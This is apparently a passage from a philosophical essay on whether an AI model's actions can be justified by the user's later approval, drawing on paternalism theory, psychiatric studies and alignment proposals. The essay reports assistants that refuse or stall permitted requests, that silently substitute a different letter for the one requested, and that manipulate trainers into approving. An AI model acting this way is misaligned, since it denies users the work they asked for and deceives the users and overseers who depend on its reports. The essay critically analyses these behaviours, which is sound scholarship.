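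For adults, Dworkin relies on agreement in advance rather than simply extending this wager. He sees nothing to gain from disguising interference, as some philosophers do when they argue that overriding an irrational adult only does what the adult's rational self would want and so isn't really interference. Odysseus gives this kind of agreement when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands, so they may ignore him when he hears the Sirens. Few people give such orders, but Dworkin thinks rational people who know their own weaknesses would accept some restrictions as a kind of insurance, especially on decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. Even for suicide, he thinks they would agree to a waiting period but not to an absolute ban.

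Dworkin also considers a driver who knows the risks but finds it too inconvenient to fasten a seat belt. After a serious crash, the driver would probably admit that the inconvenience was trivial. Dworkin points out that this is a prediction about both the consequences and how the driver will evaluate them, and that we are more reluctant to accept interference on that basis. An assistant that predicts its user will love living abroad is making the same kind of prediction.

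*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) went further and based the justification of paternalism on actual consent, including consent given after the intervention. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes Carter's conditions, which require that the person consent beforehand, consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards if someone asked or supplied a relevant piece of information. An assistant that accepted the job could apparently meet the second condition.

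One objection is that an intervention may produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. *A justification of paternalism* (Carter, 1974) addresses this by excluding consent gained by "warping" the person's preferences or resting on missing information or a logical error. This rules out brainwashing, but the job abroad is harder to classify. The assistant would have placed the user in a city where five years of ordinary life changed what they cared about, without tampering with their mind. If that counts as warping, so does much of normal upbringing, but if it doesn't, an assistant could obtain consent by picking whichever life will make its user grateful.

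Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to say when later consent should count. In his view, if brainwashing changes someone's opinion, the earlier opinion should count for more. Children who grow up in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so for them Chwang asks whether the process that led to their consent bypassed their reason. He admits leaving the details "nebulous".

Other critics deny that anything given afterwards can be consent. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) sums up their case. Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, so it has to come before the act. If a thief takes your property and you later approve, it was still theft. A right would offer little protection if people could set it aside whenever they expected you to approve later. Gunderson thinks so-called subsequent consent is more like forgiveness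 or approval.

Chwang replies that consent at any time means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and doesn't require being glad. When a graduate student cited a draft of his and asked permission afterwards, Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he didn't mind. People can also be glad of something they don't consent to. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be relieved and still demand payment for your ruined belongings. This is a good defense of subsequent consent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on later approval, because it depends on separating consent from approval.

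He also answers the worry that a person may die before consenting. We can be wrong about prior consent too, for instance if someone deceives a surgeon about what the patient said. In both cases, he argues, we could judge the act by what it was reasonable to expect. The two cases are similar in this way, but his argument works best when nobody can ask the person. His example is Mill's man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the man's ignorance justifies holding him back for a moment. Once he explains that he knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross, nobody needs to guess what he would say. The assistant with the job offer doesn't need to guess either, because the user has already answered.

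Chwang accepts that present refusal sometimes outweighs consent at another time. A man must not have sex with a woman against her will, even if he correctly predicts that she won't mind afterwards. Chwang thinks this is because sex requires special rules. But where someone lives and whom they see every day are also very personal, so it would be surprising if the rule applied only to sex.

### What psychiatric patients say later

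The psychiatrist Alan Stone put this kind of argument in a testable form. According to his "thank you" theory, patients who refuse to go into hospital will later be grateful that doctors overrode their refusal.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. The researchers interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in a hospital, 33 (52%) said in the second interview that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds in the other direction.

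This supports Stone less than it seems. The 64 included many people who had entered voluntarily, and among those whom doctors had committed, 61% still thought they hadn't needed to be there. Patients also reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, and their feelings about the admission had not improved. This makes the change of mind about needing treatment more credible, because a better mood alone would probably have softened their other answers too. But it also suggests they weren't grateful. Gardner and colleagues think patients can come to see an admission as necessary and still resent the loss of dignity.

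Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries, in *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*. They asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" After one month, 55% of the 1,809 patients they could still interview considered it more right than wrong. After three months, 63% of 1,613 did, ranging from 46% to 86% across countries. The true rates may be lower, because only half of the eligible patients took part, and people who were angry with the hospital may have been more likely to refuse.

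Approval doesn't necessarily keep rising. At 20 English hospitals outside the main sample, approval was 45% after one month and 50% after three. Across 22 hospitals in England, only 40% of 396 patients thought a year later that their admission had been justified. Different numbers of patients answered each time, so the lower figure after a year may not reflect a real decline.

Later approval also seems to depend on how staff treat patients. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, an analysis of ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of the others. Many patients also accept that they needed help without welcoming the way it came. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two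 thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognized at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Some of the patients Katsakou and colleagues interviewed believed that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough.

Gardner and colleagues adopt the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's interpretation. On his view, later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but if enough patients approve, it suggests that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. This treats approval as evidence about whether an illness had distorted the patient's judgment. The inference is reasonable for patients with acute psychosis, but it gives much less support to an assistant whose user is well, has thought about the job for a month and doesn't want it.

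Averages also hide the people who never come to approve. If a hospital relied on the 63% figure to commit a hundred people who refused, it would act against both the present and the later judgment of many of the other 37. These researchers followed only people who had been hospitalized, so their figures don't allow the comparison between branches that Howard recommends.

### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about two thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treatment and let him die, and a psychiatrist who examined him found him competent to decide. The doctors continued for months with his mother's permission, despite the agony the treatment caused him. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was glad to be alive.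 But he maintained for the rest of his life that treating him against his will had been wrong, and that he would want the freedom to refuse if it happened again.

Cowart's position is consistent. He approved of the result, which was that he had survived and had a life he enjoyed, but he did not grant his doctors a right to impose it on him. Similarly, if someone takes money from your wallet, buys a lottery ticket with it and gives you the winning ticket, you can keep the winnings without agreeing that they were entitled to take the money.

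The case refutes the simplest version of later approval, which requires only that the person be glad of how things turned out. A more careful version requires that he approve of what the doctors did. Cowart did not, so under this version the treatment was wrong. But if another patient with the same injuries and the same refusals later thanked the doctors for ignoring him, the same conduct would be right in his case and wrong in Cowart's, as with the patients who took the risky treatment. Some people would say that if the doctors could have told the two men apart in advance, they should have treated only the one who would be grateful. Others would say that a competent man's refusal is decisive, and that his later thanks are a kind of forgiveness. Cowart's own view supports the second position, since he did not think the doctors' mistake was that they predicted his feelings badly.

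Judging by later approval also makes overriding a refusal of life-saving treatment look better than it should, because only survivors can give a later verdict. If the doctors had done as Cowart asked, he would have died and could never have thanked them.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments and companies often present options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one while leaving the others open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge. A cafeteria that puts the fruit before the cake is nudging its customers. In *Nudge* (2008), they say the aim should be to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is meant to stop the cafeteria from imposing its own view of what customers should eat.

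Like the criterion of later approval, the phrase doesn't specify when people judge. More fundamentally, the economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein's approach seems to assume people have true preferences behind their inconsistent choices, which a good nudge would help them satisfy. But someone who takes whichever dessert comes first may have no such preference. Sugden also doubts that most people who eat cake see it as a failure of self-control that they want others to correct. He would rather leave people a wide range of options and let them choose as they like.

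Sunstein responds that some people have a clear goal and a nudge helps them reach it, as a navigation app helps a driver, while others struggle with self-control and would welcome help. But he accepts that some people would be content with either outcome, or would come to prefer whichever one the nudge produced, and that their judgments don't identify a single best nudge. The job offer is a self-ratifying choice of this kind, so the user will be better off as judged by themselves whichever reasons the assistant lists first, those for going or those for staying.

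Sugden's criticism seems strongest here, because any preference the assistant claims to serve is partly its own creation. However, an assistant can't follow his advice by doing nothing, since it has to list something first. It can at least tell the user that the order is arbitrary, or ask which reasons they want to start with. His objection has less force when a user has asked for help sticking to a plan, since the user has said which preference they want the assistant to support.

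### Warning, asking, declining and overriding

Suppose the user asks for an email turning down the job. The assistant could write the email and add a warning that the user spent most of last month saying how badly they wanted to leave. It could first ask whether the user wants to hear a concern. It could openly decline, and the user could write the email themselves in a few minutes. Or it could override the user by writing an email that asks the employer for more time and presenting it as the refusal they asked for.

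Expected regret is a good reason to give a warning, because an unnecessary warning does the user very little harm. It is a weaker reason to decline a request, because declining makes the user do the work themselves. Dworkin proposes two limits on paternalistic laws that also suit assistants. The authorities should bear a heavy burden of proof, and they should use the least restrictive way of achieving their aim, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. An assistant that can talk to its user nearly always has a less restrictive option than overriding them.

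Assistants that remember their users have more opportunity to put their own judgment ahead of the user's. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, examines cases in which what an assistant has inferred about a user from earlier exchanges outweighs the user's current request. In one public report, a user asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had tried to make that day, noted that the user had already announced several "final" attempts, called this procrastination and refused to help. Yang contrasts this with a programmer who had told an assistant not to write complete code because they wanted to learn. This programmer had authorized refusal in advance, as Odysseus did, and was delighted when the assistant later declined a request for complete code.

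Yang then tested six models in long conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive reversed course. In most runs, the executive asked the model to write an email offering Alex the job back, and in the rest, to announce that the role was closed to Alex. GPT-5.5 produced the requested text in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. It usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same requests without any history, and they fulfilled all 130. Of the 197 texts the models produced after the long conversations, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

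In another scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 described the plan to go public as merely on hold.

To see how such responses affect people, Yang gave 360 participants an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. When the lead investor pulled out $6,000, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. What happened next depended on the assistant's response:

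| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Questioned the decision | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Questioned it, citing their earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |

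Participants who received the substituted letter felt no more questioned by the assistant than participants whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 who sent the letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel the investment, and 34 said they now wanted to suspend it, which is what the letter did.

Someone who judged the assistant by its users' later views might therefore count those 34 cases as successes. Yang didn't ask whether participants approved of the substitution, and some would have changed their minds anyway, since 43% of those whose assistant obeyed also ended up favoring suspension. But 70% of those whose decision the assistant replaced came to favor suspension, apparently without feeling any pressure. So an assistant that overrides its user can gain agreement even when it had no good reason to expect any.

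The open responses also had a drawback. Simply asking whether people wanted to hear the assistant's view was followed by a drop of 27 percentage points in the share who sent the letter. Some who held back may have been glad of the pause, but others may have had good reason to send it. Yang suggests that systems should reserve such interruptions for decisions with high enough stakes, which would include emigrating but not requesting one more picture. The participants were managing imaginary money, and people might read a letter about their own savings more carefully.

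Under most developers' published rules, an assistant may object but should leave the decision to the user. Expected later approval can help an assistant decide whether to object. It is a poor reason to override a refusal, because a user who still refuses after hearing the objection has already taken it into account.

### People other than the user

Suppose the user really wants the job, but another candidate is ahead of them, so the assistant helps them write an anonymous letter suggesting that the other candidate lied about a qualification. The user gets the job, thrives abroad and approves of the assistant's help for the rest of their life. They know exactly what it did, their memory is accurate, and nobody has manipulated their values. The assistant still did something terrible to the other candidate.

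Less dramatic cases are probably more common. A user might ask for help with a message persuading their sister to look after their parents "for a few months", when the user intends to stay abroad for years. The assistant writes a warm and convincing message, and the sister gives up a promotion. The user may always be grateful for the message, and is likely to be more grateful if their life abroad goes well.

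Carter's theory allows for other people's claims. Van De Veer notes that she takes consent to justify an act only when there are no other relevant moral considerations, such as a disaster for other people. Dworkin likewise begins by setting aside harm to others, which nearly everyone agrees can sometimes justify compulsion. Both write about what one person may do to another for that person's own good. Using later approval as a general standard for assistants removes this restriction, and the user's satisfaction then seems to settle questions it has no bearing on.

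One possible remedy is for a developer to ask everyone the help affected, and to count the sister's verdict on the message alongside the user's. But the other candidate may never find out why they lost the job, and so would have no complaint to report. The sister might have come to love the years with her parents, but the message would still have been dishonest. And if she condemned the help while the user praised it, the developer would have to decide between them. They couldn't do so fairly by counting votes, which would favor whoever had more relatives, or by comparing how strongly people felt. They would have to consider what the assistant owed the sister, which doesn't depend on whether she or the user approves.

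The user's approval can therefore settle, at most, whether the assistant treated the user well. The user can forgive an assistant for ignoring their instructions, but has no standing to forgive a wrong it did to their sister.

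## Limiting which later approvals count

Some approvals seem to deserve more weight than others, even when the question is only whether an assistant treated its user well. If the assistant has lowered a user's standards, that user's thanks should probably count for less than the thanks of a user who has only learned how things went. If a developer knew which approvals to ignore, the criterion might still work for the rest. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide which approvals should count, and some of them replace approval with something else.

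### Judging by the values the user would have had

An assistant can't profit from changing its judge if the judge is someone it has never influenced. Carroll and colleagues include a rule of this kind among the eight objectives they compare. It scores each step by the values the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing:

Natural-shifts reward = the sum, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, of the average of R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1); θ), with θ drawn from P(θ_t | inaction)

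Bob would not have become enthusiastic about conspiracy theories if the system had left him alone, so his later enthusiasm does not count in its favor. The rule also improves on scoring everything by a person's original values, because it allows for changes in those values that would have happened without the system. If the user of the therapy chatbot was going to question his unhealthy patterns of thought anyway, the chatbot has to act in ways he would approve of after questioning them.

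But this judge doesn't have to live with the results. Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet if his assistant had done nothing, so this rule still favors pushing him into a life he would hate. People who had only ever seen ordinary news would find clickbait appealing, so the rule still favors showing clickbait to people who are now sick of it.

Suppose the user with the job offer would have stayed at home without the assistant. The judge is then the self who stayed, who rates staying 7 and going 4, so the assistant should advise staying. If the user would have gone, the same reasoning favors going. Under this rule, the assistant should therefore recommend whatever the user was already going to do when the choice is self-ratifying, and the opposite when each later self envies the other life. In the second case, the assistant advises a user who would have stayed to go abroad, because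 the self who stayed would have wished for that, and the user then wishes they had stayed.

A stricter rule forbids any influence on values. The system may choose only among policies under which the person's values develop exactly as they would have if it did nothing. This protects Bob, Derek and the people reading the news. But in all five examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate, a system following the rule does nothing, if we count showing ordinary news as doing nothing. An assistant following it could tell the user whether the employer pays for housing only if the answer wouldn't affect whether they went, since going would change their values. The rule would also prohibit most teaching and therapy.

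Both rules treat the values people would have had without the assistant as a neutral starting point. But the user's parents, a recruiter and several other apps would still have influenced those values, and some people would have ended up resigned to hunger or addicted to something. *Constructive Alignment*, which uses a similar baseline for one of its conditions, concedes that the baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

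### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to pick the right self. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if it meets this condition:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could come to have

EU_θ is the expected total reward when every step is scored by the values θ. The rule allows influence only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. A further rule, ParetoUD, selects from the policies that pass one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The other seven objectives can all favor a policy that some self would consider worse than if the system had never existed.

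If staying counts as inaction, the test for advising the user to take the job abroad looks like this:

| Who judges | Going | Staying | Accepts the advice to go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 6 | No |
| Later self who went | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Later self who stayed | 4 | 7 | No |

Two selves object, and one objection would have been enough to rule this out. A gentle hint also fails. If it gives the user a chance p of going, the self who stayed scores it 4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 3p, which is below the 7 that self gives to staying for any p above zero. The self who stayed would still object even if the present self very much wanted to go.

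In every self-ratifying choice where inaction is an option, inaction produces a self who prefers it, and that self can veto the alternatives. The assistant may therefore change someone's course only if they would otherwise later wish it had. The result also depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If the user has already accepted a job elsewhere and will go unless the assistant speaks up, the self who went vetoes any advice to stay, even though the present self would slightly prefer to stay.

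Sometimes the rule does permit action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom an AI system could persuade to do either. As a cook, Taylor would favor cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would favor teaching, but both of these future selves and the present Taylor agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. Under ParetoUD, the system should encourage one of the careers, but the rule doesn't determine which. Likewise, if the user with the job offer would lose both jobs through indecision, an assistant could push them to decide, but the rule wouldn't determine which job it should encourage.

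Agreement among selves doesn't guarantee that the person ends up more satisfied. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his situation −1. An AI system can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims to, so he now drinks two, as he originally wanted. But he rates his situation −5, because he is worried and thinks he should be drinking three. ParetoUD selects this policy because each self agrees that two units are better than one, and the rule doesn't compare being the calm man with being the anxious one. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

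The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, because every self that some policy could produce has a veto, and a more persuasive system could turn the user into more kinds of people. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system. That response is sensible for a machine that spreads conspiracy theories, but less helpful for an assistant whose user has asked for advice and has to answer the employer by Friday.

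### Approval as a minimum

Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, give later approval a smaller job. Their system maximizes an estimate of the user's well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, but it may consider only policies that meet certain conditions. One of these is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is the whole course of events up to time T, and θ_T is the user's values at that time. D measures how dissatisfied the user is on looking back, and is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The condition allows dissatisfaction up to ε. Despite the name, this is a judgment in hindsight, because the later self makes it.

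The system gains nothing from approval beyond the required minimum. A developer could apply the same idea to the bold assistant, with 80% approval, and the cautious one, with 90%. If the developer required only 75%, both would pass, and the developer would choose between them by how well their users were doing.

Suppose we measure dissatisfaction by how many points higher the later self rates the life they didn't choose. For the user with the job offer, dissatisfaction is zero whether they go or stay, so the condition permits either choice. Now suppose each later self envies the other life and rates it two points higher. A limit of one point would then forbid both going and staying, though the user has to do one of them.

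A system could still meet the condition by lowering the user's standards, so Kanwal and Tran add four more. Under epistemic integrity, the system must not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what the user wants. Inner coherence limits conflict between the user's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Bounded influence limits how far the system may move the user's values from a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, the effect of a human tutor. The last condition is a preference for keeping the user's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

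The assistant that talked its user out of the course, the promotion and the trip gave accurate reasons, so it satisfied epistemic integrity. The user approved of the advice and probably felt less inner conflict than before, because they had stopped wanting the things they turned down. Only the limit on influence, and perhaps the preference for open options, could have stopped the assistant.

The limit on influence applies to the sum of the distances between the user's values and the baseline at every step, so any lasting change eventually exceeds it. If the limit is 20 points, a user whose values settle 2 points from the baseline reaches it in ten steps, even if they wanted the change and are delighted with it. Kanwal and Tran's second limit caps the distance from the baseline at each step. They say it controls the speed of change, but a shift within the cap could happen in a single day.

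They don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure dissatisfaction or distance, which baseline to use, or where to set any of the limits. They acknowledge that these decisions involve commitments about what matters. For the job abroad, the decisions determine the answer, because the assistant may recommend the move only if the limit on influence is loose enough. Someone also has to define flourishing before the system can estimate it, even though relying on later approval was supposed to spare developers that task.

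### How the values changed

Another possibility is to accept even large changes in a person's values if they came about in the right way. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that values are malleable, and later posts in the same series distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones by how they happen, not by whether the new values are better. For example, one person suspects that jazz has something valuable in it, listens attentively for weeks, and comes to love it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both acquire the same taste, but the first person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

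A developer could choose to count later approval only when the change that led to it was legitimate. The approval of a user who moved abroad with accurate information and could have come home would count, while the cult member's would not. This rule is more permissive than requiring every possible self to agree. It also has an advantage over a ban on influence, because a system that refused to influence anyone could easily prevent legitimate changes. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither prevent legitimate changes nor cause illegitimate ones.

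However, people don't always want to be able to stop. A user might sign a two-year contract because they know that otherwise they would fly home in the first lonely month. Gradual changes are also hard to classify. Ammann describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it, and regards the change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The case of the user who gave up one opportunity after another is at least as hard, because they made every decision themselves and could have closed the app on any evening. If both later selves in the job example would come about legitimately, both of their approvals count, so the test doesn't help the assistant choose what to recommend.

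*Legitimate Deliberation*, a post about what could make an AI system trustworthy, takes a different approach to legitimacy. It defines endorsing someone's opinion, roughly, as expecting to adopt it once you learn what it is. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person always endorses their own future opinions. If you knew that you would be 70% confident of something next year, you should be 70% confident of it now. The post rejects this principle as a standard for people, because they forget things and are sometimes drunk or exhausted.

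Suppose an AI system fully endorses whatever it will come to believe after its trainers give it feedback. If it predicts that they will tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. This resembles the criterion of later approval, with the trainers as judges, and it could be very useful. But the system might manipulate the trainers into approving of the manipulation, and then take their approval as evidence that it had acted well. The proposed remedy is to train it to discount feedback it obtains by manipulating people or by taking control of how they give feedback.

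The post also argues that nobody should endorse the option that maximizes endorsement, because a system that searches for it will probably find a flaw in how people decide what to endorse. Suppose an assistant has a thousand possible replies, and the one that would get the most approval would get it by tricking people. An assistant that maximizes approval would always send that reply, but one that picked at random from the hundred with the most expected approval would send it only 1% of the time. *Legitimate Deliberation* mentions this method, called quantilizing, as the least a developer could do. It helps only if tricks are rare among the replies that people rate highly.

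Probably no one can define legitimacy without relying on the values in dispute. Both later selves could agree that lies, drugs and threats are illegitimate, whatever they think of life abroad. But suppose that, before the user decided, their parents spent a month of Sunday lunches explaining how much they would miss them. The self who stayed may remember this as a family thinking something through together, while the self who went may remember it as pressure. The test of whether someone directed the change themselves also gives weight to independence, which the user would come to value abroad.

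One reader of *Legitimate Deliberation* similarly objects that ideas of legitimacy are themselves preferences about how to resolve conflicts between preferences, and that people hold conflicting ones that could lead to different results. The post treats legitimacy as too complex for a simple definition and lists dozens of features of good reasoning, such as valid logic and the absence of an agenda. The hope is that people and AI systems could start with a rough idea and correct it together. That seems promising for excluding the worst kinds of influence, but less so for choosing between the family lunches and a recruiter's free weekend in the new city.

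### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence about those values. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

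They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the user's values and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people and might refuse to harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, because raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would want it for themselves. A developer could treat later verdicts the same way, by asking the user who went abroad whether the assistant set out the choice fairly, rather than whether they are glad they went.

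Under this approach, the assistant can describe the job, the distance from home and how such moves tend to change people, and its conduct is equally good whichever later self the user becomes. It would also refuse to help with the anonymous letter about the other candidate, even if the user would later be grateful. But some users want a recommendation, and an adviser who never gives one on hard questions isn't much help to them. The ideal also allows only "normatively acceptable" changes in values, so it still needs an account of which changes those are.

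Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest how developers might build in this kind of neutrality. An assistant that adds up its scores across different requests has an incentive to talk users into requests that are easy to satisfy. They propose that the assistant instead rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests and have no preference between sequences, though they say it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale. If we extended this idea to values, the assistant could know how best to help a user who goes and how best to help one who stays, without preferring either choice. However, it would be just as neutral about whether Bob became a conspiracy theorist.

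A defender of preferences could accept all these norms and still deny that they replace preferences, because the norms may just be a reliable way of giving people what they want. A doctor's duty to obtain consent, for example, protects patients from bad guesses about their wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves separate the procedure a system follows from the standard that justifies it, so the defender can treat the norms as the procedure and preferences as the standard.

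The defender could also ask where the norms get their authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate the norms, and where there is no actual agreement, they would consider what people would hypothetically agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) likewise argues for principles that different parties would collectively endorse after a fair process. The norms' authority therefore still depends on approval, although the approval now comes from everyone concerned and applies to general rules. Hypothetical agreement also has the same problem as idealized judges, since people might agree to different things under different imagined conditions.

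Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the authority comes from the fairness of the agreement, not from how well it satisfies anyone's preferences. Even if that doesn't persuade a preference theorist, approving a rule differs from approving help already received. People can agree on a rule before they know which later self they will become, and an assistant can't change a whole society's standards by working on one user. This protection would be weaker if most people consulted the same few assistants, because those assistants could gradually change what everyone expects of an assistant. A fixed list of norms would also become outdated as users and the world change. Tomašev and colleagues find the same fault in training on preferences, since the standard stays as it was when developers collected the data.

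People may agree more easily on a minimum. *Position* (2026) proposes a floor of properties that no system may violate, with room for many different values above it, and accepts that this excludes "a vast array of actual human preferences". Helping the user deceive their sister would fall below any plausible floor. Going abroad and staying at home are both well above it, so that choice remains the user's.
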